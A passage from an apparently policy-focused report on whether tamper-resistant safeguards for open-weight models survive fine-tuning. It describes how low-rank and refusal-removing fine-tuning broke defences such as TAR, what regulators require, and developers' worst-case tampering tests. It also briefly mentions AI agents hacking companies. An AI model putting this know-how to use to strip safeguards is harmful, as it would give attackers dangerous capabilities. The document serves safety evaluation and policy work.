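independent ones. Nobody has published *ρ* for these attacks. If it were 0.8, the 20 variants would be worth about 1.2 independent attacks, and even at 0.5 they would be worth only 1.9. "Extensive red teaming evaluations against 28 test-time adversaries" was an accurate description of the work, but most readers would take it to mean a greater variety of attackers than there was.

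The TAR paper reported which of the 28 attacks worked, so an attacker can start with those. The average across all 28 would be the right figure only if the attacker picked one at random and tried it once.

Misleading averages are common elsewhere in machine learning. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined ten public leaderboards that rank models by their average score over many tasks. For each pair of leading models, Oh checked whether the gap was more than negligible compared with the variation between tasks, whether the higher-ranked model won on more than 60% of tasks, and whether the order stayed the same when a fifth of the tasks were removed. In more than half of the pairs, the higher-ranked model failed at least one check. On a test with 57 subjects, such failures were about as common using all the subjects as using only seven.

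Oh argues that better reporting would need no new experiments and is held back by habits and institutions. But these checks would not be enough to support a security claim. TAR would probably pass all three in a comparison with the older methods, because it beat them by a wide margin under nearly every attack, yet it could still be useless against an attacker who chose low-rank fine-tuning. A defence can do badly in a few tests and still be better than another, but a single successful attack within the threat model disproves a claim that attackers cannot remove a safeguard.

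### One claim on its way from paper to policy

The table follows the claim about TAR through five texts and shows what happened to two important qualifications: low-rank attacks broke the defence, and the defended model had lost general ability.

| Text | Claim | Low-rank failure | Loss of ability | Other caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body and appendix of the TAR paper, August 2024 | Robust to a wide range of attacks | Stated | Stated, from 67.3% to 54.9% | Attackers can eventually get around it |
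| Abstract of the same paper | Lasts for thousands of steps | Omitted | Omitted | None |
| Mazeika's talk, October 2024 | "Actually works" | Omitted | Stated without a figure | None |
| *Beyond the Binary*, dated July 2025 | Shows promise | Omitted | Omitted | Such methods are at an early stage |
| Opinion piece by Özcan and colleagues | Tamper resistance is a promising idea | Only as a general criticism | Only as a general criticism | No method is without problems |

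The largest loss of qualifications happened inside the paper, between the body and the abstract. Tamirisa and colleagues wrote in the abstract that adversaries could not remove the safeguards and that the method preserved harmless capabilities. Taken literally, the first claim contradicts their result for low-rank fine-tuning. The second is generous, because if guessing scores 25%, a fall from 67.3% to 54.9% removes about 29% of the model's performance above chance. In an appendix, they added that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance, and that it should only supplement wider efforts to protect society. A policymaker who read only the abstract would have missed all of this. They made the abstract more modest only months later.

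Mazeika's talk lasted only a few minutes, so some omissions were unavoidable. But Mazeika mentioned that the method reduced the model's general ability and had been extensively red teamed, and did not mention the attacks that had succeeded, including a popular form of fine-tuning.

*Beyond the Binary* keeps the general qualifications. It describes TAR and two other approaches as early-stage, with considerable uncertainties, and says that today's safeguards can be unreliable. It recommends that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks are under control, and it does not propose releasing anything because TAR exists.

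*Beyond the Binary* says that TAR resists removal while remaining effective for its intended uses, citing an article in the magazine *Wired* rather than the TAR paper. It also cites the re-test by Qi and colleagues, but only for the point that well-meaning users can weaken a safeguard by accident. It omits the re-test's main finding about TAR, which was that deliberate attacks defeated it. By July 2025, that re-test had been public for seven months. The term "early-stage" suggests a defence that still needs testing, so a reader would learn that the method was immature but not that outsiders had already tested and broken it.

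Özcan and the same two colleagues are more candid in their opinion piece. They no longer name TAR, but they report that researchers have criticised such approaches for weakening useful capabilities or being too easy to circumvent. Claims therefore do not always become stronger when they are retold for a wider audience, since the text written for the widest audience included both missing qualifications in a general form.

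Small changes of wording can still matter. In the copy published by the news site Transformer, Özcan and colleagues report OpenAI's conclusion that its gpt-oss model did not pose "substantially" greater danger than existing models. In the copy on their own institute's website, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel write that it posed no greater danger, which rules out the smaller increase that the Transformer wording allows. It is unclear which wording came first. OpenAI's conclusion was about a model with its safeguards removed, not about durability, but the example shows how easily a qualification can be lost.

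This is one claim and may not be typical. TAR attracted an unusual amount of attention, and a less prominent defence might never reach a policy paper.

### Is it fair to blame the authors?

Defence authors can reply that they usually state their limits. The RepNoise and TAR papers both report weaknesses that later proved important, and a regulator who relies on an abstract when the full paper is free to read is partly responsible for the mistake. This answers a charge of dishonesty, but it doesn't fully justify leaving the limits out of the abstract, since authors know that many people will read nothing else. Tamirisa and colleagues could have added one short sentence to the TAR abstract saying that low-rank fine-tuning still removed the safeguard.

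Early methods also need room to develop. If journals and conferences accepted only unbreakable defences, researchers would have little to publish and few partial successes to build on. Even Qi and colleagues think it may be possible to improve both of the defences they broke.

An average score across attacks helps researchers choose which defence to improve. Suppose one defence fails against two of 28 attacks and another fails against all 28, and the model scores 60% after each successful attack and 25% after each failed one. Both defences have a worst score of 60%, but their averages are 27.5% and 60%. A researcher should prefer the first, but could not tell them apart from the worst score alone. A developer deciding whether to publish dangerous weights should not rely on either defence. Reporting both figures together serves both readers.

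Failures can also be exaggerated. People who re-test defences benefit from a dramatic result too, and they can call a defence "broken" whether any beginner can defeat it or it fails only against attacks its inventors never claimed to stop. Funders who heard only that every defence had been broken might stop funding the field. Özcan and colleagues think it is far too early to dismiss these methods and want developers to invest more in them.

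How much each error matters depends on who makes it. A funder who wrongly gives up on tamper resistance could delay a useful safeguard for years, so for funders, overstating its failures may well be the worse mistake. A developer who wrongly distrusts a safeguard loses the benefits of openness for a while but can still publish the weights if better evidence arrives, whereas one who wrongly trusts it and publishes cannot undo the release.

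## What regulators accept as evidence that a safeguard lasts

A developer might publish dangerous weights because of an overstated claim about a safeguard. A regulator could prevent this, but only if the rules required evidence that the safeguard survives modification and someone competent checked that evidence. The European Union comes closest to this. Developers who sign its Code of Practice promise to test their safeguards against attacks such as fine-tuning, but they choose how strong an attacker to assume, and officials may not receive the full results until after the weights are public. California and New York mainly require developers to publish what they do about catastrophic risk, and set no standard that a safeguard must meet.

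### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers who publish the weights still have these duties. The Act excuses open-source developers from some documentation, but not if the model poses systemic risk, according to the text in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online edition of the Code.

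These developers must evaluate their models with up-to-date methods, and conduct and document adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. They can do the testing themselves or hire independent outsiders, according to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the Act's preamble. The wording of this requirement, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces, does not mention fine-tuning or published weights, so a developer might argue that it had complied by attacking its model only through prompts, even if it was about to publish the weights.

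The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is more specific, and sets out how developers can meet the Act's requirements for systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show compliance with the Act by following the Code. The page lists OpenAI, Google and Mistral AI as signatories, but not Z.ai, DeepSeek or Meta. Under *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

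### How the Code treats fine-tuning attacks

Signatories commit to using safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how they will release the model. Samwald and colleagues give fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks as examples of such pressure, so a developer that plans to publish weights could hardly justify leaving out fine-tuning. Signatories must also test their safeguards, and the more their case for acceptable risk depends on a safeguard, the broader and deeper the tests must be. A company that would not release its model without the safeguard must therefore provide the most evidence.

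Some of the Code's advice would have exposed mistakes in the tests of RepNoise and TAR. Samwald and colleagues suggest repeating tests under different conditions, which could have shown that the order of the examples mattered. They also suggest keeping test data out of training, which the RepNoise team had failed to do.

Signatories can release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable with a safety margin to spare. The margin has to allow for the possibility that people will get around the safeguards, and for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Write *r*ₛ for the risk with the safeguard intact, *r*ᵤ for the risk without it, and *f* for the probability that someone removes it. The expected risk is then

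(1 − *f*) *r*ₛ + *f* *r*ᵤ

The Code already requires developers to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers bring out the model's full capabilities, which gives rough values for *r*ₛ and *r*ᵤ. Suppose an intact safeguard would cut the risk by 90%. If *f* is 70%, the rough failure rate for defences tested only by their inventors, the expected risk falls by 27%. But Samwald and colleagues prescribe no formula, and a developer who trusted the published scores might set *f* at 5% and conclude that the same safeguard cuts the expected risk by more than 85%.

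The Code is also much vaguer about people who tamper with a model than about people who might steal one. For theft, it describes outside attackers as comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. For tampering, testers have to match the skills of the "misuse actors" in the developer's own risk scenarios, so a developer whose scenarios include only unskilled attackers can run a weak test. The attacks that broke TAR cost under $20 each, so €1 million would pay for at least 50,000 of them.

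Samwald and colleagues require evaluations to be reproducible and list successful peer review as one way to show this. The results must also be accurate within the test and hold outside it, which peer review does not establish. A leading conference accepted the RepNoise paper, and Qi and colleagues reproduced its figures, but the defence still failed.

Signatories normally have to involve independent outside evaluators. They can go ahead without them if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified, though they must then allow for the extra uncertainty. They can also skip outside evaluation for a model that is as safe as an earlier one whose risks they judged acceptable. This second exception could carry a mistake about the earlier model over to the newer one. If the earlier judgment depended on a safeguard that somebody later breaks, the developer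 has up to six months to find another model for comparison or do the full assessment, and the newer model's weights may be public throughout that time.

### Who reads the evidence, and when

A signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a report containing its reasons for release, its test results and the known limits of its safeguards. The report is due by the time of release, but the signatory can release the model without waiting for the office's approval. If the office believes the signatory is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The interim report must contain the reasons for release but can omit the detailed test results. Officials could therefore learn on release day that a signatory trusts its safeguard but not see the detailed test results until three weeks later.

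Regulators should at least know that the model is coming, because developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, the Commission has also had the power since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, test models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can evaluate models before release and restrict their access to the market, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. An order to withdraw a model would do little once people had downloaded its weights.

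Officials also need time and expertise to judge a durability claim. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a study that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The re-test of RepNoise and TAR had ten authors, and a unit of 36 could not give many models that much attention.

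If outsiders break a safeguard after release, the signatory has to update its report within a reasonable time. Samwald and colleagues list new developments that undermine earlier evaluations among the grounds for an update. For open weights, the updated report would mainly help officials assess the developer's next model.

The person who strips the safeguard will rarely take on the developer's duties. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A successful attack on TAR used roughly a millionth of the compute used to train the underlying Llama model.

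The EU's systemic-risk rules probably do not apply to biological models such as Evo 2, even though data filtering was part of the public case for releasing it. The same guidelines apply to models that can generate language or turn text into images or video, and a model that predicts DNA does neither. Developers have until August 2027 to bring covered models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

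### What California and New York ask

California nearly adopted a stricter rule. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Derivatives included copies that other people had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than 30 million times what a successful attack on TAR needed, so a developer who relied on a tamper-resistant safeguard would have needed good reason to expect it to last. The developer could still have cited its use of a peer-reviewed defence as evidence of care, and a court might have had to decide, perhaps years later, whether relying on that defence was reasonable.

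California's SB 53, signed in 2025 and in effect since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, apply safeguards and use outside evaluators. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. But they don't have to show that a safeguard survives fine-tuning, and no official has to approve their evidence, so a report could comply with SB 53 and still contain an untested claim that a safeguard lasts.

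The main protection against such a claim is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the state attorney general can enforce with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that repeated TAR's claims in September 2024 might have qualified for this exemption, but a company that repeated them today would have to explain why it ignored the re-test.

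New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required their testing to consider whether people could modify the model in ways that increased the risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to SB 53. The amended Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets up an oversight office and requires faster incident reporting, but drops the ban on deployment. It seems to leave developers who make untested durability claims in much the same position as in California.

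### Voluntary guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks more relevant questions, but its guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, is voluntary. The second draft, from January 2025, advises developers to have testers try to get around safeguards and to consider what people could do to a model once they have its weights. The developer decides whether the results are good enough.

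In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), Tse, Galeev and colleagues treat tests of a model's worst-case abilities under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before open release. They also want developers to consider other ways of changing a model, such as cutting out parts of the network or merging it with another model. Citing Qi and colleagues, they warn that durability tests can lead reviewers to trust a safeguard too much. They conclude that estimates of the remaining risk should carry wider uncertainty for open-weight models than for models that developers keep on their own servers.

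Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones by risk. Developers can publish a model's weights in full if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and maliciously fine-tuned versions of it. A safeguard can therefore help a model qualify only if it still works after such fine-tuning. Models with higher but tolerable risk get a restricted or staged release, and developers withhold models that cross a red line.

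The framework's weakness is that developers classify their own models by overall judgment instead of a fixed test. The consultancy Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, and both present the staged release of GLM-5.3 as good practice. In their account, outside security partners tested the model first, and Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations, but they report no result from a worst-case fine-tuning test. Researchers at Anthropic later found that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards most of the time. The release came before the framework, so Z.ai did not break an earlier promise, but the release is a poor example of how to check that a safeguard lasts.

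Chinese official guidance is less demanding on this point. According to Tse and colleagues, a framework from China's national cybersecurity standards committee calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and specify prohibited uses. A developer could do all of this without trying to remove its own safeguards. Voluntary commitments are also hard to check from outside. *Beyond the Binary* noted in 2025 that nobody could verify whether companies followed their own safety frameworks or whether the frameworks worked.

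### A filing that cites a published defence

Suppose a company has trained a language model with 400 billion parameters, and both are large enough for all these laws to apply. The company's tests show that the model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. The company adds a tamper-resistant defence from a peer-reviewed paper and prepares to publish the weights. It has not attacked its own model, and its filing cites the paper's result, an average score close to guessing after 28 attacks on a model with 8 billion parameters.

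| Instrument | Must the developer show that the safeguard survives modification? | Who judges the evidence? | Likely response to the filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, in effect, for open weights | The developer, then the AI Office | Question it |
| EU AI Act, for a developer outside the Code | Not explicitly | The Commission | Uncertain |
| SB 53 | No | Nobody in advance; the attorney general can challenge false statements | Accept it, unless it is misleading |
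| RAISE Act, as amended | Apparently not | A state office and the attorney general, mostly afterwards | Probably accept it |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, as part of reasonable care | Outside auditors and the courts | Would probably have questioned it |
| NIST AI 800-1 (draft) | Recommended | The developer | Question it, with no power to act |
| Open-weight framework by Tse and colleagues | Yes, if the case for release depends on it | The developer | Question it, with no power to act |

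The AI Office would have good grounds to object. The Code requires signatories to test how well their own safeguards work, and a score from a much smaller model does not meet that requirement. Signatories must also consider whether anyone has already circumvented the safeguard, so the company could not ignore a published re-test. In California, the same filing would probably be lawful if the company described its evidence honestly. If the company had built a DNA model instead, most of these rules would not apply.

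A more careful company would be harder to refuse. It could run the paper's 28 attacks on its own model and repeat them with the training examples in different orders. It could also hire an outside firm to do the same for 20 business days, a period that Samwald and colleagues consider appropriate for most evaluations. If every attack failed, the company could argue that it had met each relevant part of the Code. The dispute would then be whether those attacks were still state of the art, and the AI Office would need someone able to design an adaptive attack on the defence to settle it.

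### Whether any regulator has relied on such a claim

No authority is publicly known to have cleared a release, or declined to challenge one, because a developer claimed that its safeguard resisted tampering, so this part of the risk is so far a prediction.

The EU has only recently begun enforcing its AI rules. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents hacked other companies, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI must remain under human direction*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this inquiry as the first test of the rules, but it concerns a different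 danger from tampering with released weights.

A case could exist without outsiders knowing. The Act requires the Commission to keep developers' documents confidential, and the AI Office held technical discussions with developers for a year before its enforcement powers began. An official might have read a durability claim during that year and not objected. But developers such as Thinking Machines have avoided relying on durable safeguards when they publish weights, so regulators may have had few such claims to judge. If the forecast comes true, it will probably happen out of public view, when an official with too little time accepts a peer-reviewed paper without looking further.

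### Would strict proof rule out open release?

Advocates of open models can object that nobody could meet a strict standard, because no tester can try every attack. A rule that required proof would therefore ban open weights above some level of ability, which would benefit companies that sell access to closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, fear regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models.

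The objection is right about proof, but regulators can ask for the results of serious attempts to remove the safeguard from the model in question. They need this evidence only from developers whose case for release depends on the safeguard lasting. Under the Code, for example, developers do not have to show that a safeguard lasts if they assume that someone will remove it and show that the altered model would add little danger.

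Anthropic argued in a July 2026 statement that all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory safety testing before release. It denied ever seeking a ban on open weights and welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from limits on open ones, so its support for testing does not resolve the concern about regulatory capture. But a rule covering both would favour closed models less than a rule covering only open ones, and exempting weaker models would spare most small developers the cost of testing.

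The objection to a strict rule still applies to models that would be dangerous without their safeguards. Such a rule would probably prevent their full release today, because no published defence has good enough evidence that it works. People could not then run and adapt these models freely, though Tse and colleagues point out that access for vetted researchers, or controlled downloads for approved users, would preserve many of the benefits.

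The rule would also have to apply across countries. If one country withholds a model, attackers can use an equally capable one published elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges that testing would need to be global, with China's participation, to be effective. Otherwise, strict rules in Europe might do more to change who publishes dangerous weights than to prevent their publication.

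## Release decisions that assume the safeguard will be removed

A developer that assumes its safeguard will be removed doesn't have to show that the safeguard lasts. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as it could make them, then based its release decision partly on what those copies could do. Thinking Machines did something similar with Inkling in July 2026. This kind of justification depends on how hard the developer tried to make the model dangerous and on what it compared the result with.

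### Setting the failure rate to one

In the formula for expected risk, (1 − *f*) *r*ₛ + *f* *r*ᵤ, a developer who makes this assumption sets *f*, the probability that someone removes the safeguard, to 1. That leaves only *r*ᵤ, the risk without the safeguard. It no longer matters how the safeguard did in its inventors' tests, whether those results carry over to a larger model, or how much an attacker would have to spend. The argument for release becomes much shorter:

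1. The developer brought out as much dangerous ability as a capable attacker could.
2. That much ability is acceptable in public hands.
3. So the developer can publish the weights.

Setting *f* to 1 is not very pessimistic for a popular model, since one person can strip the safeguard and share the result. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) argues that releasing a fine-tunable model amounts to also releasing its "evil twin", an equally capable copy that will help with anything.

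Refusal scores, which developers commonly publish, are almost no help in estimating *r*ᵤ. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), nine leading models, open and closed, all score between 98.0% and 99.8% on one refusal test, although their abilities differ widely. The published version of gpt-oss scored zero on a set of detailed questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing and made it somewhat more skilled, it beat the experts' score of about 20%.

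### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the means to collect specialised data and a computing budget of up to seven figures in dollars. It also assumed that this attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making behaviour that earns a high score more likely. It first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its other abilities. It then trained one version to be better at biology with a web browser, and another to be better at hacking exercises. It left out a third danger that it tracks, AI that improves itself, because it thought gpt-oss was far from a worrying level and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

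OpenAI's threshold of concern was what it calls "High" capability, which in biology means that a model can give novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. Its main reference point was o3, a closed model that it had already judged to be below High. The table compares the altered versions of gpt-oss with human experts and o3.

| Test | Compared with experts | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
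| Detailed questions on biological threats | Better | Worse |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | Below the experts' consensus answers (80%) | About equal |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Below the median expert (42%) | Worse |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Below a strong expert (36%) | Worse |
| Professional-level hacking exercises | No human score | 3 percentage points worse |
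| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | No human score | Both scored zero |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from access to a browser. Neither helped with hacking, where the original model had never refused the test questions. The other methods OpenAI tried for hacking added at most four percentage points.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three existing open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the altered gpt-oss averaged 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's model and about the same as o3. On most of OpenAI's own biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not substantially advance them. It said these results contributed to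 its decision to release.

The experiment also showed that reducing the biology data used to train gpt-oss provided very little protection. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous biology and roughly halved several biology datasets. But after it trained the refusals out of both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data had not been halved, the two did about equally well on biology.

The conclusion that gpt-oss was below the High threshold is less reassuring than it sounds. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates dangerous abilities in AI models, describes o3 as close to that threshold. By METR's account, o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, but not on finding errors in published laboratory procedures. The conclusion therefore depended a good deal on whether that one skill is really what a novice lacks to make a weapon.

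### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise its method before the release. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as urgent. OpenAI added training material on finding errors in laboratory procedures, the model's weakest skill. It also wrote a new test of that skill using procedures that experts had not put online, replaced an outdated virology test, and tried a better way of running the model in the hacking exercises.

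These changes made the attempt more serious, but the reviewers worked within narrow limits. METR could recommend only steps that OpenAI could complete within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. It first received material from an altered o4-mini, not gpt-oss, and it reviewed the method without running its own attack. Nobody asked METR whether OpenAI should publish the weights. A nondisclosure agreement also required OpenAI's approval for METR's public account of the review. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an early draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

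OpenAI only partly met METR's urgent request to define clear criteria for calling a model High. It said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore see that the altered model scored below o3 on most tests, but they cannot tell how far below the High threshold it was.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

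Inkling has 975 billion parameters, compared with 117 billion for gpt-oss, and accepts images and audio as well as text. Thinking Machines tested what Inkling knew about weapons and hacking and whether it could use that knowledge. The company also tested the model's responses to a broad range of harmful requests, including some paired with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages.

Four outside organisations had early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users. FAR.AI, several of whose researchers co-wrote *Jailbreak-Tuning*, tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity. Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage.

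Thinking Machines Lab studied versions of Inkling fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests and found them comparable to existing open models. This study is the most relevant part for somebody who plans to alter the weights, but readers have to take its conclusion on trust because the model card gives Inkling's refusal scores but no scores for these versions. Testing a model with its refusals suppressed also measures only what it can already do. OpenAI went further and trained gpt-oss to become more skilled, as a determined attacker might.

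In other ways, Thinking Machines asked for more. It wrote that a finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient", and it considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or how easily it can be customised, would make existing dangers easier to exploit. Thinking Machines also did not rely on data filtering to reduce dangerous capabilities. It calls this an active research question, not an established solution, despite the encouraging results in *Deep Ignorance*.

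### Few developers report such a test

Casper and colleagues checked what developers had written about safety for ten families of open-weight language models released in 2025, choosing the most downloaded family from each of ten organisations as of that October. The developers of six families mentioned curating training data for safety. Only the developer of gpt-oss reported testing what the model could do after tampering. The developers of the image and video models they also checked reported no such tests, although people commonly use those models to make deepfakes. None of the developers mentioned tamper-resistant training, so none of these releases openly relied on it.

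A developer that reports no test may still have run one, as Casper and colleagues point out, but an unpublished test gives outsiders no reason for confidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute named data curation and full-access audits, in which the auditor can alter the model, as the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk. It called tests of worst-case ability after adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step" for open releases. METR's review of gpt-oss was useful but fell well short of a full-access audit.

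Inkling shows that OpenAI's test was not a one-off, but the record of other leading releases since then is patchy. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on two hacking benchmarks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, but neither the model card nor Z.ai's later account of the release includes a result from a tampering test. In November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was available only through Moonshot's online service, the company promised to publish the model's full weights, as the software developer Willison (2026) noted. Moonshot may well test the model under tampering before releasing the weights, and other developers may have run such tests for their autumn releases, so this record does not show that the practice has stalled.

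A test can justify a release only if a bad result would have stopped it, and a company that has already announced a date will find it harder to stop the release. Axios reported that Z.ai set the two-week delay for GLM-5.3's weights while the safety work was still to come.

### When the test is too weak

Suppose *d*(*t*) is the dangerous ability of a model after somebody has altered it by method *t*. The worst case is

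*A* = max *d*(*t*), taken over every method *t* that an attacker could afford

A developer can try only some of these methods, so its best result sets a lower limit on *A*. Finding that an altered model is dangerous is conclusive, but failing to find danger may only mean that the developer missed a better method. Similarly, the lowest removal cost the developer finds is only an upper limit on the true minimum, because an untried method might have a lower one.

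This can lead to a second kind of false assurance, in which people trust a release because they think the model is weak, when nobody has tried hard enough to make it strong. A company that wants to publish a model has the same conflict of interest as the inventors of a defence, because a half-hearted attack makes the model look harmless just as it makes a defence look good. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tampering tests, developers may miss harmful capabilities and may be tempted to game evaluations with superficial safeguards.

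Even so, a capability test is usually safer to rely on. Someone who removes a safeguard mostly recovers ability that the model already has, and one trick that the developer overlooked can cut the cost from thousands of dollars to a few. Adding ability is harder, and OpenAI's further attempts to improve gpt-oss at hacking gained very little. A large company with good data and its own training software has a fair chance of getting close to what most attackers could achieve, but a small developer that spends an afternoon removing refusals can't claim the same.

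The tests can also miss a rare success. OpenAI reports running 30 trials for its simulated network attacks. If a model fails 30 times in a row at one task, its true success rate could still be nearly 10% per attempt, and at that rate it would succeed at least once in 12 attempts about 70% of the time. Because gpt-oss failed at all five scenarios, a rate that high in all of them is unlikely, but zero observed successes don't show that the true rate is zero.

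OpenAI acknowledges that its testing may have missed something. Its specialised training data was fairly small, its tools for running the model were simple, and it did not try restoring the documents it had filtered out. It also did not fully explore better software around the model, and others have found that a system that delegates parts of a task to several agents can do better at hacking.

That last gap will widen as people build better tools for running the model. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each exercise to solve 75% of the professional hacking set. It thought a well-funded group working offline might be able to make that many attempts, but that needing so many would likely deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. If running the model becomes ten times cheaper, 367 attempts will cost about as much as 37 do now.

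METR notes another route that the test did not cover. A biology company with more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker could heavily retrain the model for legitimate work and publish the result, which somebody else could then misuse. OpenAI treated this as outside its threat model.

Before it releases a model's weights, a developer has to allow for later methods that could raise the model's score on tests of dangerous capabilities. If it thinks those methods might add ten points, it should hold back any model already within ten points of the limit. This requires a defined limit, which is a practical reason for OpenAI to publish its thresholds.

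### No worse than what is already out there

Both companies relied partly on a comparison with existing open models. This is reasonable because withholding a model that adds little to what attackers can already download would deprive everyone else of it and barely improve safety.

The comparison doesn't show that the existing models are safe. Nine of the ten language-model families that Casper and colleagues checked came with no report of a tampering test. If one developer releases a dangerous model by mistake and nobody notices, every later developer can pass the comparison by pointing to that model, even if the comparison itself is sound.

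Small increases in capability can also accumulate across releases. Suppose each new release scores four points higher than the best open model before it, and each developer reasonably calls that difference immaterial. After five releases, the best open model scores 20 points higher, but no one has decided that a 20-point increase was acceptable. OpenAI warns about this and says that developers should also consider absolute risk. It did so for gpt-oss by using o3 as a reference, but that still relies on an earlier judgment about acceptable risk, now for one of its own models instead of other companies' models.

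The baseline has been rising quickly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.3 then raised the baseline again. In tests by Anthropic's researchers, as quoted by Willison, it took full control of a target program in 4% of trials, compared with none for GLM-5.2 and 6% for Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model. A model with GLM-5.3's hacking ability would clearly have advanced the open frontier in July 2026, when Thinking Machines assessed Inkling, but by September its developer could have truthfully said that it added nothing new.

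The risk a release adds to that of existing open models also depends on the hardware each model needs. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes in its compressed form. If two models are equally dangerous but only one runs on hardware that a small group can afford, releasing that one adds real risk even when the other is already public. OpenAI acknowledges that its comparison left out how easy each model is to run and fine-tune. It also compared its altered gpt-oss with open models that it had not fine-tuned, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them. That errs on the side of caution for this release, but it leaves the worst case for the other models unknown.

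Government tests don't necessarily cover the removal of safeguards. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. It added that it had tested only attacks through prompts, and that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards however robust they are. A later developer who cited GLM-5.2 as a safe baseline because of that finding would be misreading it.

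### What a safeguard is still for

Once a developer has decided that a model is acceptable without its safeguard, adding the safeguard can only reduce the risk. It prevents some accidents and casual misuse. If the capability test missed a dangerous capability, a safeguard that is hard to remove also gives defenders a little time, though with present methods that might be only minutes.

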